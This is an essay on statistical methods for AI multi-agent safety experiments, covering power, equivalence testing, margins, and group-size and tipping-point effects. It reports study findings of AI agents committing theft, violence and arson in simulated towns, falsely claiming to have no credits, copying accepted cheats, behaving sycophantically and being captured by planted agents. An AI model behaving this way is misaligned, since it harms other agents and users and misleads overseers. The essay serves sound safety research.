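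A theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky implies that comments should make no difference in these markets if the traders are fully rational, since trading alone reveals the information. Galanis therefore predicted a null and found one. But an imprecise experiment will usually "confirm" a prediction of no effect, as Galanis recognises, and clustering by only 12 teams makes the estimates less precise. The theorem also implies that accuracy shouldn't depend on how hard the reasoning is. That prediction failed, and in the hardest markets the typical final price was no better than a coin toss. So these agents aren't fully rational traders, and the theorem provides little independent support for the null on comments.

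Galanis used simulations to estimate how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Each simulation kept the real design, added an effect of known size, and redrew the random variation between and within teams to generate new outcomes. It then applied the paper's statistical test. Galanis ran 1,000 simulations for each effect size to find the smallest effect that the test detected in 80% of them. With no added effect, the test gave false positives 4% to 7% of the time, so it was working as intended. Unlike observed power, this method doesn't take its effect sizes from the result.

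The sample could have missed a difference in log error of about 1.6 between markets with and without comments, which is nearly a third of the average error of 5.2. The minimum detectable effect was about 0.8 because the analysis measures the effect as a deviation from the overall average, which is half the gap between the two groups. Galanis describes 0.8 as 7% of the standard deviation and therefore informative, but this comparison makes the effect sound smaller than it is, because a few disastrously wrong markets made the standard deviation large. A gap of 1.6 is about what would result if comments changed the share of completely wrong markets by 5 percentage points, which could matter a great deal to someone who relies on the prices.

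The estimated gap has a 95% interval of roughly −1.8 to +1.0, so the data are stronger evidence against a large loss of accuracy from comments than against a useful gain.

The other nulls vary in quality. The minimum detectable effect of market length was about 2 units. The simulations covered no effect of the starting price large enough to detect, so that null is very weak evidence about the average. Galanis also looked at the median market, which the disasters hardly affect. In the second-hardest type of market, the median error was 0.28 and the minimum detectable effect of an instruction to trade strategically was 0.38, so the experiment could have missed the effect even if the instruction had eliminated the median error.

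In the hardest type, the corresponding figures were 0.69 and 0.36, and Galanis calls that null highly informative. However, the calculations for the median treat markets as independent rather than grouping them by team, so the true minimum detectable effect could be larger. The 12 teams aren't fully independent either, because the model Gemini 3 Flash appears in three of them.

Galanis also repeated the main analysis without clustering, which makes significant results easier to get. Comments and the strategic instruction still had no significant effect. But markets with six rounds of trading now differed significantly from those with three, and markets whose agents had received a summary of earlier results differed significantly from those whose agents had not. These last two null results depend on how cautious the analysis is, so it would be unwise to read them as evidence of no effect.

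Apart from any problem with sample size, the strategic instruction may not have worked. It told agents to maximise their profits over all rounds instead of only the current one. The null result could mean that the agents traded strategically without affecting accuracy, as the theorem implies, or that they never traded strategically. Galanis looked for signs of planning by comparing the agents' private notes with their public comments. The private notes averaged 84 words and the public comments 40, so the agents did hold information back, but the strategic instruction widened this gap by less than one word in the main estimate.

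The timing of honest comments suggests even more strongly that the agents weren't planning ahead. An agent loses nothing by revealing its information on its last turn, so one that plans ahead should wait until then. Honesty did rise in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which were the possible lengths of a market. But it rose in round 6 even when the market had nine rounds, and the first two traders, whose last turns came earlier, showed little or no increase on those turns. The agents seemed to be reacting to the familiar numbers 3, 6 and 9. The null result for the strategic instruction is therefore poor evidence about what happens when agents do trade strategically, and running more markets with the same models wouldn't help.

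### Zero crimes among ten agents

The choice of unit matters most when an experiment is long and expensive, because it will have few runs and a great deal of data from each. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations by the company Emergence AI in which ten agents lived in a virtual town for 15 days. The agents could talk, vote, trade, steal, punch each other and burn down buildings, though the rules prohibited theft, violence and arson. The towns differed only in the models that ran the agents.

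Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, reports no crimes in the town where Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran all ten agents. It reports 683 in the Gemini 3 Flash town, 352 in a town with a mixture of models, 183 in the Grok 4.1 Fast town and 2 in the GPT-5 mini town. The Grok and GPT-5 mini towns ended early because all their agents died.

If the ten Claude agents were independent, seeing no crimes would put an upper bound of 26%, at 95% confidence, on the share of such agents that commit a crime in 15 days. But they spent those days together, and a single theft could have started a feud. If the town counts as one run, the bound is 1 − 0.05, or 95%. One run without a crime is good evidence only against the idea that nearly every run would contain one.

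The company ran each configuration several times, but it doesn't say how many and reports only one "representative" run for each. If there were five Claude runs and none had any crimes, the bound would be 45%. Some may have had crimes, since Akkil and colleagues write that each town's general character was consistent across runs while the numbers varied. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) rebuilt the simulation with Grok agents, and crimes ranged from 0 to 33 across three runs of one unchanged condition. Publishing the crime count for every run would easily settle whether all the Claude runs were free of crime.

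The contrast between the models is more convincing than the count of zero alone. Hundreds of crimes in one town and none in another would be surprising if the models behaved alike, especially since the company saw the same general pattern when it repeated the experiment. Akkil and colleagues reasonably make no statistical claims about how the models rank. The count of zero also covers only certain acts. In the Claude town, the researchers confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged others for credits while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town.

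Emergence AI suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers, because agents running on Claude committed crimes in the mixed town but not in the Claude town. The strength of this evidence depends almost entirely on whether the unit is the action, the agent or the run. The mixed town's two Claude agents committed 3 violations in 8,168 actions. If the ten agents in the Claude town were about as active and broke the rules at the same rate, about 15 violations would be expected there, and finding none would be extremely unlikely if the actions were independent. But a single agent committed all three violations in the mixed town. Counted by agent, 1 of 2 broke the rules in the mixed town and 0 of 10 did in the Claude town, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.17. Counted by run, there is only one published town of each kind, so no test can distinguish peer influence from ordinary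 variation between towns.

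## Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Researchers can show that an effect is smaller than any they would care about, although no experiment can show that it is exactly zero. The usual method is the equivalence test, which originated in drug research.

### The equivalence test, step by step

Researchers first choose the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing it in advance. Suppose the researchers in the invented experiment choose a change of 10 percentage points in rule-breaking. Their margin then runs from −10 to +10 points.

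An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect, so a study with too little data fails to reject that assumption. An equivalence test assumes instead that the effect is at least as large as the margin, and researchers need data to reject that. Because the effect could be too large in either direction, they run two one-sided tests. In one they try to reject a true difference of +10 points or more, and in the other a true difference of −10 points or less. They can claim equivalence only if both tests are significant.

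Suppose that the margin is ±10 percentage points, and that 20 of 200 control runs and 24 of 200 exposed runs contain a violation. The difference is 2 points, with a standard error of 3.1. It is 2.6 standard errors below the upper limit of the margin (p = 0.005) and 3.8 above the lower limit (p < 0.001), so the researchers can claim equivalence. With a margin of ±5 points, the difference would be only about one standard error below the upper limit (p = 0.17), and they could not claim equivalence.

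A 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion without separate tests. Here it runs from −3.1 to +7.1 points, which is inside ±10 but not inside ±5. The level is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% chance of error. The true difference can't be above +10 and below −10 at once, so the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%.

If both arms have the same true rate *p*, the number of independent runs per arm for 80% power is

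*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

The 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 in the ordinary formula because the observed difference can now be too large in either direction, and each direction gets half of the 20% risk of failure.

| Margin | Independent runs per arm, if both true rates are 10% |
|---|---|
| ±20 points | about 40 |
| ±10 points | about 155 |
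| ±5 points | about 620 |
| ±2 points | about 3,850 |
| ±1 point | about 15,400 |

With ten runs per arm and one violation in each arm, the 90% interval for the difference in rates is about ±22 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence within ±10 points. The table assumes that the true effect is zero. If exposure instead raises the rate by 3 points, showing that the effect is within ±10 points takes about 255 runs per arm.

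When only an increase would matter, researchers can drop the lower limit and run a single non-inferiority test. Ruling out an increase of 10 points then takes about 112 runs per arm.

### Found, bounded or undecided

An ordinary test and an equivalence test on the same data can lead to three verdicts. If researchers can reject an effect of zero, they have found an effect. If they can reject every effect size outside the margin, they have bounded the effect. If they can do neither, the question is undecided. The first two verdicts can both hold, as in the last row of this table of invented results.

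| Violations, control and exposed | Difference | 90% interval | Verdict with a margin of ±10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 and 3 of 10 | +20 | −8 to +48 | Undecided |
| 20 of 200 and 24 of 200 | +2 | −3 to +7 | Bounded |
| 20 of 200 and 50 of 200 | +15 | +9 to +21 | Found |
| 200 of 2,000 and 260 of 2,000 | +3 | +1 to +5 | Found and bounded |

To show that an effect is too small to matter, the whole confidence interval must fall inside the margin, not just the estimate. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives the example of researchers who want to show that carrying heavy boxes doesn't change people's mood. The groups differ by 0.32 points on a mood scale, and the margin is ±0.5. With 15 people per group, the result is inconclusive because the 90% interval, −0.99 to +0.35, extends beyond the margin. With the same averages and 200 people per group,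 the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142. It excludes zero and lies within the margin, so the researchers have found a difference and shown that it is too small to matter.

A faulty experiment can pass an equivalence test. If no agent opens the teammate's file, the two arms are the same, and with enough runs the test will show equivalence even if exposure has an effect. A weak classifier causes a milder version of this problem by shrinking the measured effect. If its J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.55, a true effect of 10 points appears as 5.5, so the researchers should test against a margin of ±5.5. With the error rates used earlier, that takes about 530 runs per arm instead of 155.

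### Bayes factors for the null

A Bayes factor for the null, written BF₀₁, is how many times more probable the data are if there is no effect than if there is one. Unlike a p-value, it can support "no effect". To calculate it, researchers have to say which effect sizes they would expect if there were an effect. *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* explains that the calculation averages over the possible effect sizes, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand.

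That choice can matter a lot. Take the result of 20 and 24 violations in 200 runs each, and suppose that exposure, if it has an effect, is equally likely to raise the rate by any amount up to some maximum.

| Largest increase thought possible | BF₀₁ for the same data |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.4 |
| 20 points | 2.8 |
| 40 points | 5.6 |
| 90 points | 12.7 |

Most increases between 0 and 90 points fit these data very badly, which lowers the average fit for "there is an effect" and makes "no effect" look better. The wide range has some basis, since Vaid found that seeing an accepted cheat had a 90-point effect. But someone worried about a 5-point effect would learn little from a Bayes factor of 12.7, because it mostly reflects the evidence against much larger effects.

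Bayes factors can therefore disagree with equivalence tests. In a small experiment, the Bayes factor may favour the null while the equivalence test is inconclusive. If there is one violation in ten runs in each arm and the control rate is known to be 10%, BF₀₁ is about 5.5 when any higher rate is equally likely under the alternative, but the 90% interval for the difference extends to 22 points. In a large experiment, the Bayes factor may favour an effect that the equivalence test shows is too small to matter. With 200 and 260 violations in 2,000 runs each, the data favour an effect by about 11 to 1 if the alternative allows effects of up to 20 points, although an equivalence test shows that the effect is smaller than 5 points.

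A Bayes factor and an equivalence test can give conflicting answers that are both correct, because they test different hypotheses. The Bayes factor compares an effect of exactly zero with a range of other effects, while the equivalence test compares effects too small to matter with larger ones. van Ravenzwaaij, Monden and colleagues (2019), in *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs*, extend the Bayes factor to questions about margins. This removes much of the conflict, though the result still depends on the assumed effect sizes. For a safety decision, the confidence interval is usually more useful because it shows how large the harm could still be. A Bayes factor suits a theory that predicts exactly zero, and careful researchers report it for several assumed ranges of effect sizes.

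### Where three studies from 2026 got their margins

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested a claim about LatentMAS, a system in which agents exchange internal data instead of text. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache. In LatentMAS, one agent passes this cache to the next, and the developers credit the system's gains to the "latent thoughts" inside. If they are right, giving the receiving agent a cache from a different question should make its answers worse.

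For their audit, Cheng and colleagues set a margin of ±2.8 points before anyone saw the results, because LatentMAS's developers had reported an average gain of 2.8% over a version that used text. Each comparison used 500 questions and five seeds. A seed is one complete pass through the questions, with its own random choices in the receiver's answers. The analysis treated the five seeds, not the 2,500 answers, as the sample. In seven of the nine comparisons, the sign of the difference varied between seeds.

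All seven comparisons with Qwen3 models established equivalence. In one of them, the correct cache had a detectable advantage of 1.5 points, but the effect was still shown to be smaller than the equivalence margin. In the two comparisons with Mistral-Nemo-12B, the 90% intervals were also inside the margin, but the p-values rose to 0.067 after a correction for testing two tasks. Cheng and colleagues followed their plan and reported that equivalence was not established.

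A positive control makes these null results much more convincing. When only the sending agent knew the facts needed for an answer, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly with the right cache, but only about 24% with a cache that lacked those facts. Swapping the cache could therefore show a large effect when the receiver needed the information, but on ordinary benchmarks the receiver could usually work out the answer alone.

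However, the margin is generous. Ruling out an effect of 2.8 points shows that the matching cache doesn't account for the whole claimed gain, but it could still account for much of it. Only two of the seven comparisons would have passed at ±1 point, and none at ±0.5. Another audit of the same system, by Zhang and Emu, was inconclusive at a margin of ±1 point with at most three seeds. The two audits don't conflict, because they used different margins. Varying the seed also measures only the randomness in answers to a fixed set of questions, so the evidence that the result holds for other questions comes from the repetition across benchmarks.

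In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects. They moved an instruction about reply format from the user's objection into the original question. The study's one confirmed null came from Qwen3-4B writing free-form answers to 196 questions, where the move changed the rate at which the model adopted the user's answer by 0.7 points. The result narrowly passed an equivalence test with a margin of ±4.5 points fixed beforehand (p = 0.04), and BF₀₁ was 11.9.

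On 36 multiple-choice questions, the same model's rate fell by 7.8 points. Gupta and colleagues give a wider bound of ±15.2 points for this comparison because it has fewer questions, and they rightly call the result unresolved. But a margin should not widen as the sample shrinks. A 10-point effect matters as much in a study with 36 questions as in one with 196, and wider margins would make it easier to claim equivalence from a small study. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with a full-precision version of the model, the rate fell by 11.1 points, a statistically significant drop.

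For one comparison in their study, a Bayes factor and an equivalence test would probably point to different conclusions. Naming an answer in the objection raised the rate by 4.3 points across 28 questions, and they said, based on a BF₀₁ of 3.95, that the data favour the null. An equivalence test using the ±4.5 margin from the confirmed null would almost certainly fail, because the estimate is so close to the limit.

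Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when a newer version of a language model takes over scoring research proposals. They fixed no margins in advance, but for each null result they calculated the smallest margin at which an equivalence test would have passed. They call these margins exclusion bounds and do not claim equivalence. For example, giving both versions the same facts about a proposal narrowed the gap between their scores by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data exclude a change of 0.143 or more.

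The distinction matters because any dataset passes an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough. Even results of 1 of 10 and 3 of 10 are "equivalent" within ±49 percentage points. An exploratory result from Zhang and Yang suggested that notes on a proposal's flaws narrowed the gap by 0.214 standard deviations. Their replication, with another pair of models and 33 proposals, gave an estimate of −0.082, but the exclusion bound was ±0.427, about twice the original effect. They call the replication null in the main text but say in the appendix that it should count as inconclusive, which is the better description.

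Statisticians disagree about whether such bounds can replace a fixed margin. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, note that too small a margin reduces power and too large a margin makes the claim meaningless. They also object that an effect will always pass a test whose margin was taken from the data. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, reply that the bound is still a valid statement about the effect. They argue that it also serves readers better because readers face different losses, so one developer may tolerate a 5-point increase that another can't. But the bound is valid only if the researchers fix the confidence level beforehand. To look through several levels and pick one, they need a different method, which Koobs and Koning supply.

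A safety paper can easily publish the bound for anyone to compare with their own limit, and also use the word "equivalent" only for a margin that the researchers fixed before seeing the data.

### Choosing a margin for safety

*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* gives a clear example of how to report an equivalence test. The example uses a margin of 0.20 standard deviations because psychologists conventionally call that a small effect. That convention is unrelated to the damage an AI agent could do, so the margin in a safety experiment should be based on how much additional harm a developer could accept.

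Suppose a company will run 10,000 team tasks a month. A margin of 5 points would allow up to 500 additional violations a month. If the company could tolerate only 100, the margin has to be 1 point. Ruling out an increase of that size over a control rate of 10% takes about 11,000 runs per arm. If the company can't do that many runs, the experiment can't settle the question, and the company will have to rely on safeguards and monitoring.

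Rare, severe harms need much smaller margins. If a single agent deletes a customer's data in 0.1% of tasks and a team does so in 1%, the risk is ten times as high, but the difference is less than 1 percentage point. Even ruling out a doubling, from 0.1% to 0.2%, takes roughly 12,000 runs per arm. Researchers can instead count a more common warning sign, such as blocked attempts to delete data, but they then need separate evidence that the warning sign and the harm rise together.

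Small effects can also add up over many interactions. Suppose that each message in a long task has a 0.1% chance of leading to a violation, and that a change in the team raises this to 0.2%. Over 100 independent messages, the chance of at least one violation rises from 9.5% to 18.1%. Researchers should therefore set the margin for the whole task, or divide it by roughly the number of messages to get a margin for each message. The total could grow faster if agents copy one another's violations. Zhang and Yang similarly warn that their bounds don't cover small effects that build up over repeated use.

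Wrongly ruling out a harm is often worse than wrongly giving up on a remedy, so for harms it makes sense to choose a small margin and a stricter error rate. Reducing the risk of a false all-clear from 5% to 1% takes about 60% more runs.

For a remedy, the margin is the smallest gain that would justify its cost. A short safety document that costs almost nothing might be worth keeping for a gain of 2 points, while a review process that doubles the cost of each run might need a gain of 15. When the result is inconclusive, it is usually reasonable to keep a cheap safeguard, but an expensive one may need a larger experiment first.

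### Whether group chat and mutual critique help teams

Srinivasan and colleagues call group chat and mutual critique unreliable, meaning that these remedies don't reliably close the whole gap between a team and a single agent. A developer choosing safeguards also needs to know whether the remedies help at all. The tests in the paper's main charts don't show this, because they compare each kind of team with the single agent, so a remedy that closes half the gap can still count as a failure. The paper contains no equivalence test.

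A separate analysis does compare group chat with the ordinary team, and it produced the non-significant gain of 12.5 points on the sepsis task, averaged over five models. The paper doesn't give the standard error, but it must be at least 12.5 / 1.96 = 6.4 points, or the gain would be significant at the 5% level. The upper end of the 90% confidence interval is therefore at least 12.5 + 1.645 × 6.4, or about 23 points. The average gap between teams and single agents was 24 points, so the data don't rule out that group chat closes almost all of it, and the result is inconclusive for any reasonable margin.

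On the second task, a news recommender scored on how little misinformation it shows, group chat helped. The average gain was 4.3 points with a p-value below 0.01, so the standard error was at most 1.7 points and the 90% interval lies within about +1.5 to +7. Even the top of that range is below the average gap of 12.4 points, so the benefit is too small to close the gap. Both calculations rely on standard errors from only five groups of runs per arrangement, one for each model, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

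The averages also hide large differences between models.

| Model | Sepsis: gap between single agent and team | Sepsis: gain from group chat | Recommender: gap | Recommender: gain from group chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | +54.2 | 3.1 | +2.9 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | +15.9 | 16.6 | +8.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 12.0 | +2.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 | 13.8 | +9.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | +6.3 | 14.6 | −0.5 |

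Sepsis scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. With about 30 runs per arrangement, the 90% interval for group chat's effect on one model is roughly ±12 points. Group chat clearly helped Mythos Preview a lot and may have closed its gap. For Opus 4.6, the interval runs from about −15 to +9, which rules out closing a 35-point gap but not a gain of 5 points. Sonnet 4.6 had hardly any gap to close, so its result is poor evidence about whether group chat works.

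There is also some evidence of how chat helps. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it missed sepsis cases and tried to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 74% of the gain from chat on the sepsis task, and that part of the gain was significant. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the behaviours caused the gain, because they observed the behaviours and did not assign them.

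The evidence on mutual critique is much thinner. In the mutual-critique teams, a reviewer had to approve each piece of code before its author could mark it as finished. The reviewer was a dedicated agent, another coder or the project manager, with either an ordinary or a safety-focused prompt. The paper shows the results only in charts and leaves these teams out of the analysis that estimates gains over the ordinary team. With about 30 runs per arrangement, a comparison for one model would have 80% power to detect only gains of at least about 20 points on the sepsis task and 13 on the recommender. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore found no reliable benefit from critique, but did not rule out a moderate one. Showing that critique changes the sepsis score by less than 10 points would take about 125 runs per arrangement for each model, and showing that it changes the score by less than 5 points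 would take about 500.

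## Whether a null at one scale holds at another

An equivalence test can rule out effects above a chosen size only in groups like the ones tested. If researchers show that teams of nine agents behave as safely as single agents, a company that runs 900 agents still has to judge whether the result applies. "Scale" can also mean how many agents the researchers planted to misbehave, how long the agents interacted, or how capable their model was. A sound null result may not hold when any of these changes.

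### Agents, planted agents, time and capability

A rare event is more likely to occur when there are more agents. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule unprompted, and the others then copy it. In 30 runs with ten agents each, there is only a 26% chance that even one agent breaks the rule, so the experiment will probably find nothing. In a single run with 1,000 agents, the chance is 63%.

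Researchers can plant the first violation instead of waiting for it, and this may give a very different result. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares such failures to epidemics, which need a first case and a population that can catch the disease. The researchers saw little harm without planted behaviour, but agents were highly susceptible when they received unsafe work from a modified model. The researchers didn't measure how often a first case arises naturally, or whether one would spread through a whole population. Vaid's agents likewise hardly ever cheated when the shared record was empty, whether in teams of 7 or 256, but they usually copied an accepted cheat.

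The share of planted agents matters too. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) started with populations whose agents had all settled on one of two names, then added agents that always used the other name. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% (a single agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the name. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. A researcher who planted 25% for that reason would see some populations convert completely and others fail to convert, though those others might still convert if more agents were planted.

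A null result can depend on how long the agents interact, which is easy to overlook because every experiment has to stop somewhere. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) had 12 agents decide repeatedly, in pairs, whether to escalate a security alert or dismiss it. Some were planted and always chose to dismiss. A population counted as captured when at least 75% of the honest agents were choosing dismissal at the end of three rounds in a row. With six planted agents, and honest agents able to read each other's reasons, capture did not occur within 20 rounds in any of four runs. It did occur in the runs that lasted 60 rounds.

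The risk of capture could have been the same before and after round 20. If it were a constant 2% per round, 33% of runs would be captured within 20 rounds and 70% within 60. Four runs of 20 rounds would then all be clean about 20% of the time. Four clean runs are weak evidence even about the risk within 20 rounds, since the upper 95% bound on the share of runs captured is 53%.

More capable models don't always behave more safely in groups. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), groups of four agents shared a limited resource. Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet, overloaded it 72.5% of the time, compared with 53.8% for smaller models from the same developers. The researchers caution that the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, such as the personalities they gave the agents. Still, a null result with a weak model may only show that the model was too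 erratic to synchronize with the other agents.

### A naming game with up to 10,000 agents

The most detailed evidence on group size comes from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). The experiments used a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and none is told to seek group-wide agreement, but nearly all populations ended up using a single word.

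Running thousands of language models for hundreds of rounds would be very expensive. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five interactions can be in only 1,365 memory states. Flint and colleagues therefore asked each model for its probability of choosing each word in every state, and stored the answers in a table, which they call a policy. Simulated agents then looked up their probabilities in the table. The researchers extracted policies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) for 11 pairs of words.

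Larger populations settled on the same word more consistently, until one word won every time a population reached agreement. Two agents were enough for this with Llama and the pair "short" and "tall", but with Qwen and the pair "Black" and "White", chance still affected the outcome in populations of about 10,000.

Population size could also change which word won. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". An experiment with two to five agents would have found no reversal, however many runs it included. The researchers concluded that "testing a single group size is not enough either", according to City St George's, the London university where two of them work.

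The number of runs needed also changes with group size. A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between "White" and "African", but larger populations settled on "African" more often. The table's last two columns show how hard it would be to distinguish each rate from 50%.

| Agents | Runs that settle on "African" | Runs needed for 80% power | Chance of detection with 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | about 200 | about 12% |
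| 10 | 72.0% | about 38 | about 50% |
| 100 | 98.1% | about 6 | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | about 6 | nearly 100% |

(In the preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) reported 62.6% for groups of three, which would take about 120 runs to distinguish from 50%.)

Even if a bias is present at every group size, a team with 20 runs at each size would probably report no bias among 3 agents, an uncertain result among 10 and a very strong bias among 100. The team could then wrongly conclude that the bias begins between 10 and 100 agents. To compare sizes fairly, it needs more runs for the small groups. Those runs use few agents each, so 200 runs of 3 agents take 600 agents in total, the same as 6 runs of 100.

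The simulations are only as accurate as the policies they use. Flint and colleagues compared simulated populations with real ones for three combinations of model and word pair, and found close agreement. However, they had only 50 real runs at each population size, or 20 for Llama. With 50 runs and a true rate near 50%, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a discrepancy only if it were about 20 percentage points or larger. A second check is more convincing. For 64 memory states of one model, they compared the stored probability with 1,000 actual answers per state. Four states differed significantly at the 5% level, and about three would be expected by chance.

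"Misalignment" in the title means a mismatch between what agents prefer alone and what the group settles on. The experiments show that behaviour can change with group size even when every agent follows the same policy, but they don't show that larger groups are more harmful.

### Tipping points

Some effects are almost invisible until a group passes a threshold. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied such thresholds in nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Each agent sees the current opinions of all the others, with no memory of earlier rounds, and chooses which opinion to support. The researchers update one agent at a time and watch where the group ends up.

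They describe the state of the group by *m*, the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. It runs from −1 to +1 and is 0 when the group is evenly split. For almost all the models and pairs, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion followed one formula:

P(*m*) = ½[tanh β(*m* + *h*) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and the bias, *h*, measures how much they favour the first opinion regardless of what other agents think. The same formula describes magnets, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbours and with an outside magnetic field.

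A group stops drifting when agents choose each opinion as often as the group already holds it, which means that *m* = tanh β(*m* + *h*). If β is above 1 and the bias is small, this equation has three solutions. Two are stable, one on each side. The third is the tipping point between them. As the bias grows, the tipping point moves towards the stable state on the disfavoured side until they meet and both disappear. At that moment the curve just touches the line it used to cross, so its slope, β(1 − *m*²), equals 1. Solving for *m* and substituting it into the equation gives the critical bias:

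*h*c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

A group can remain on the side its members disfavour only if β is above 1 and the size of the bias is below *h*c. De Marzo and colleagues call this a collectively misaligned state. As in the naming game, "misaligned" means contrary to the models' own preferences. Some of the pairs of options were harmless, such as pizza and pasta.

With β = 2, the critical bias is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. At a bias of 0.2, which is below the critical value, the tipping point is *m* ≈ −0.43, where about 71.5% of agents hold the disfavoured opinion.

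If researchers start with 60% of agents on the disfavoured side, *m* is −0.2. This cancels the bias, so an agent that updates has a 50% chance of choosing either opinion. The disfavoured share falls from 60% towards 50%, which weakens the majority's pull, and it keeps falling to about 1%. If researchers start with 80%, an agent that updates has an 83% chance of choosing the disfavoured opinion, and the majority grows until it settles at about 94%. An experiment that tried only 60% would find no lasting effect and could easily miss how close the group was to tipping.

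With a bias of 0.4, the group has no stable misaligned state. Even if every agent starts with the disfavoured opinion, the group eventually adopts the favoured one. A null at 80% would then be a good guide to what happens at 95%, unlike the null at 60% in the previous example.

These calculations describe very large groups. Random variation can move small groups across the tipping point in either direction. The following table applies the same formula to groups of different sizes, again with β = 2 and *h* = 0.2. It gives the probability that the disfavoured share reaches 90% before it falls to 10%.

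| Agents | Starting with 60% on the disfavoured side | Starting with 80% on the disfavoured side |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 79% |
| 50 | 6% | 83% |
| 500 | less than 0.1% | more than 99.9% |

The threshold is sharp with 500 agents but hard to see with 10. Small groups are also less likely to stay misaligned, because they can soon return to alignment by chance.

De Marzo and colleagues ran groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents with the opinions "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the groups consistently moved towards gender self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some runs ended on each side, and when 90% did, virtually all runs stayed there. But when the opinions were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model always moved to renewable energy. Llama 3.1 8B also always returned to its preferred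 side, even on the gender pair. A null result for one topic or model is therefore weak evidence about another.

More than 60% of the pairs tested with Gemma 3 27B met the condition for a lasting misaligned state, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the condition, the researchers picked 20 pairs for each model and ran each pair ten times, starting with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The condition separated the pairs that stayed misaligned from those that recovered. "Lasting" means the state outlived the experiment, since chance would eventually end it in any finite group.

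### Testing a series of sizes or doses

Researchers can look for a threshold by running the same experiment at several doses, such as different numbers of planted agents. De Marzo and colleagues did this with stubborn agents, which never change their opinion. The next table shows predictions calculated from their equations for 50 regular agents, with β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, when the group starts on its favoured side and all the stubborn agents hold the other opinion. The calculation does not account for chance.

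| Stubborn agents | Regular agents with the disfavoured opinion | After the stubborn agents leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 4% | 1% |
| 15 | 8% | 1% |
| 25 | 95% | 94% |

The tipping point is at about 20 stubborn agents. A team that tested no more than 15 would see a modest effect that vanished when the stubborn agents left. A straight line through the team's last two results would predict about 16% at 25 stubborn agents, but the equations give 95%.

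Not every group behaves like this. When Magistrali and Shani hid each agent's reasons from the others, the average probability that an honest agent dismissed an alert rose gradually, from about 53% with no planted agents to 61%, 66% and 68% with two, four and five among the 12. The average moved back towards its original level after the researchers replaced the planted agents. Their fitted model has only one stable state, although its margin of error doesn't quite rule out a second.

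A series of four or five doses can distinguish these patterns if it extends beyond the levels expected in use. It helps to space the first doses widely and then add more where the outcome changes fastest. If 15 planted agents have little effect and 25 convert the whole group, trying 20 and then either 17 or 23 narrows the threshold to a range of two or three agents. This works only if more planted agents never reduce the effect, so a few of the first doses should cover the whole range.

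Individual runs often reveal a threshold better than the average does. Near a threshold, some runs may end with 5% of agents misbehaving and others with 95%, so a sudden increase in variation between runs may mean a threshold is near, even if the average has hardly moved. Measuring this variation takes several runs at each dose.

The result can also depend on the group's starting state. De Marzo and colleagues raised the number of stubborn agents in steps and then lowered it again. Groups with two stable states held different opinions at the same number of stubborn agents, depending on whether that number was rising or falling. Researchers who start every run with well-behaved agents can miss this effect, so at least some runs should start from a misaligned group or continue after the planted agents are removed.

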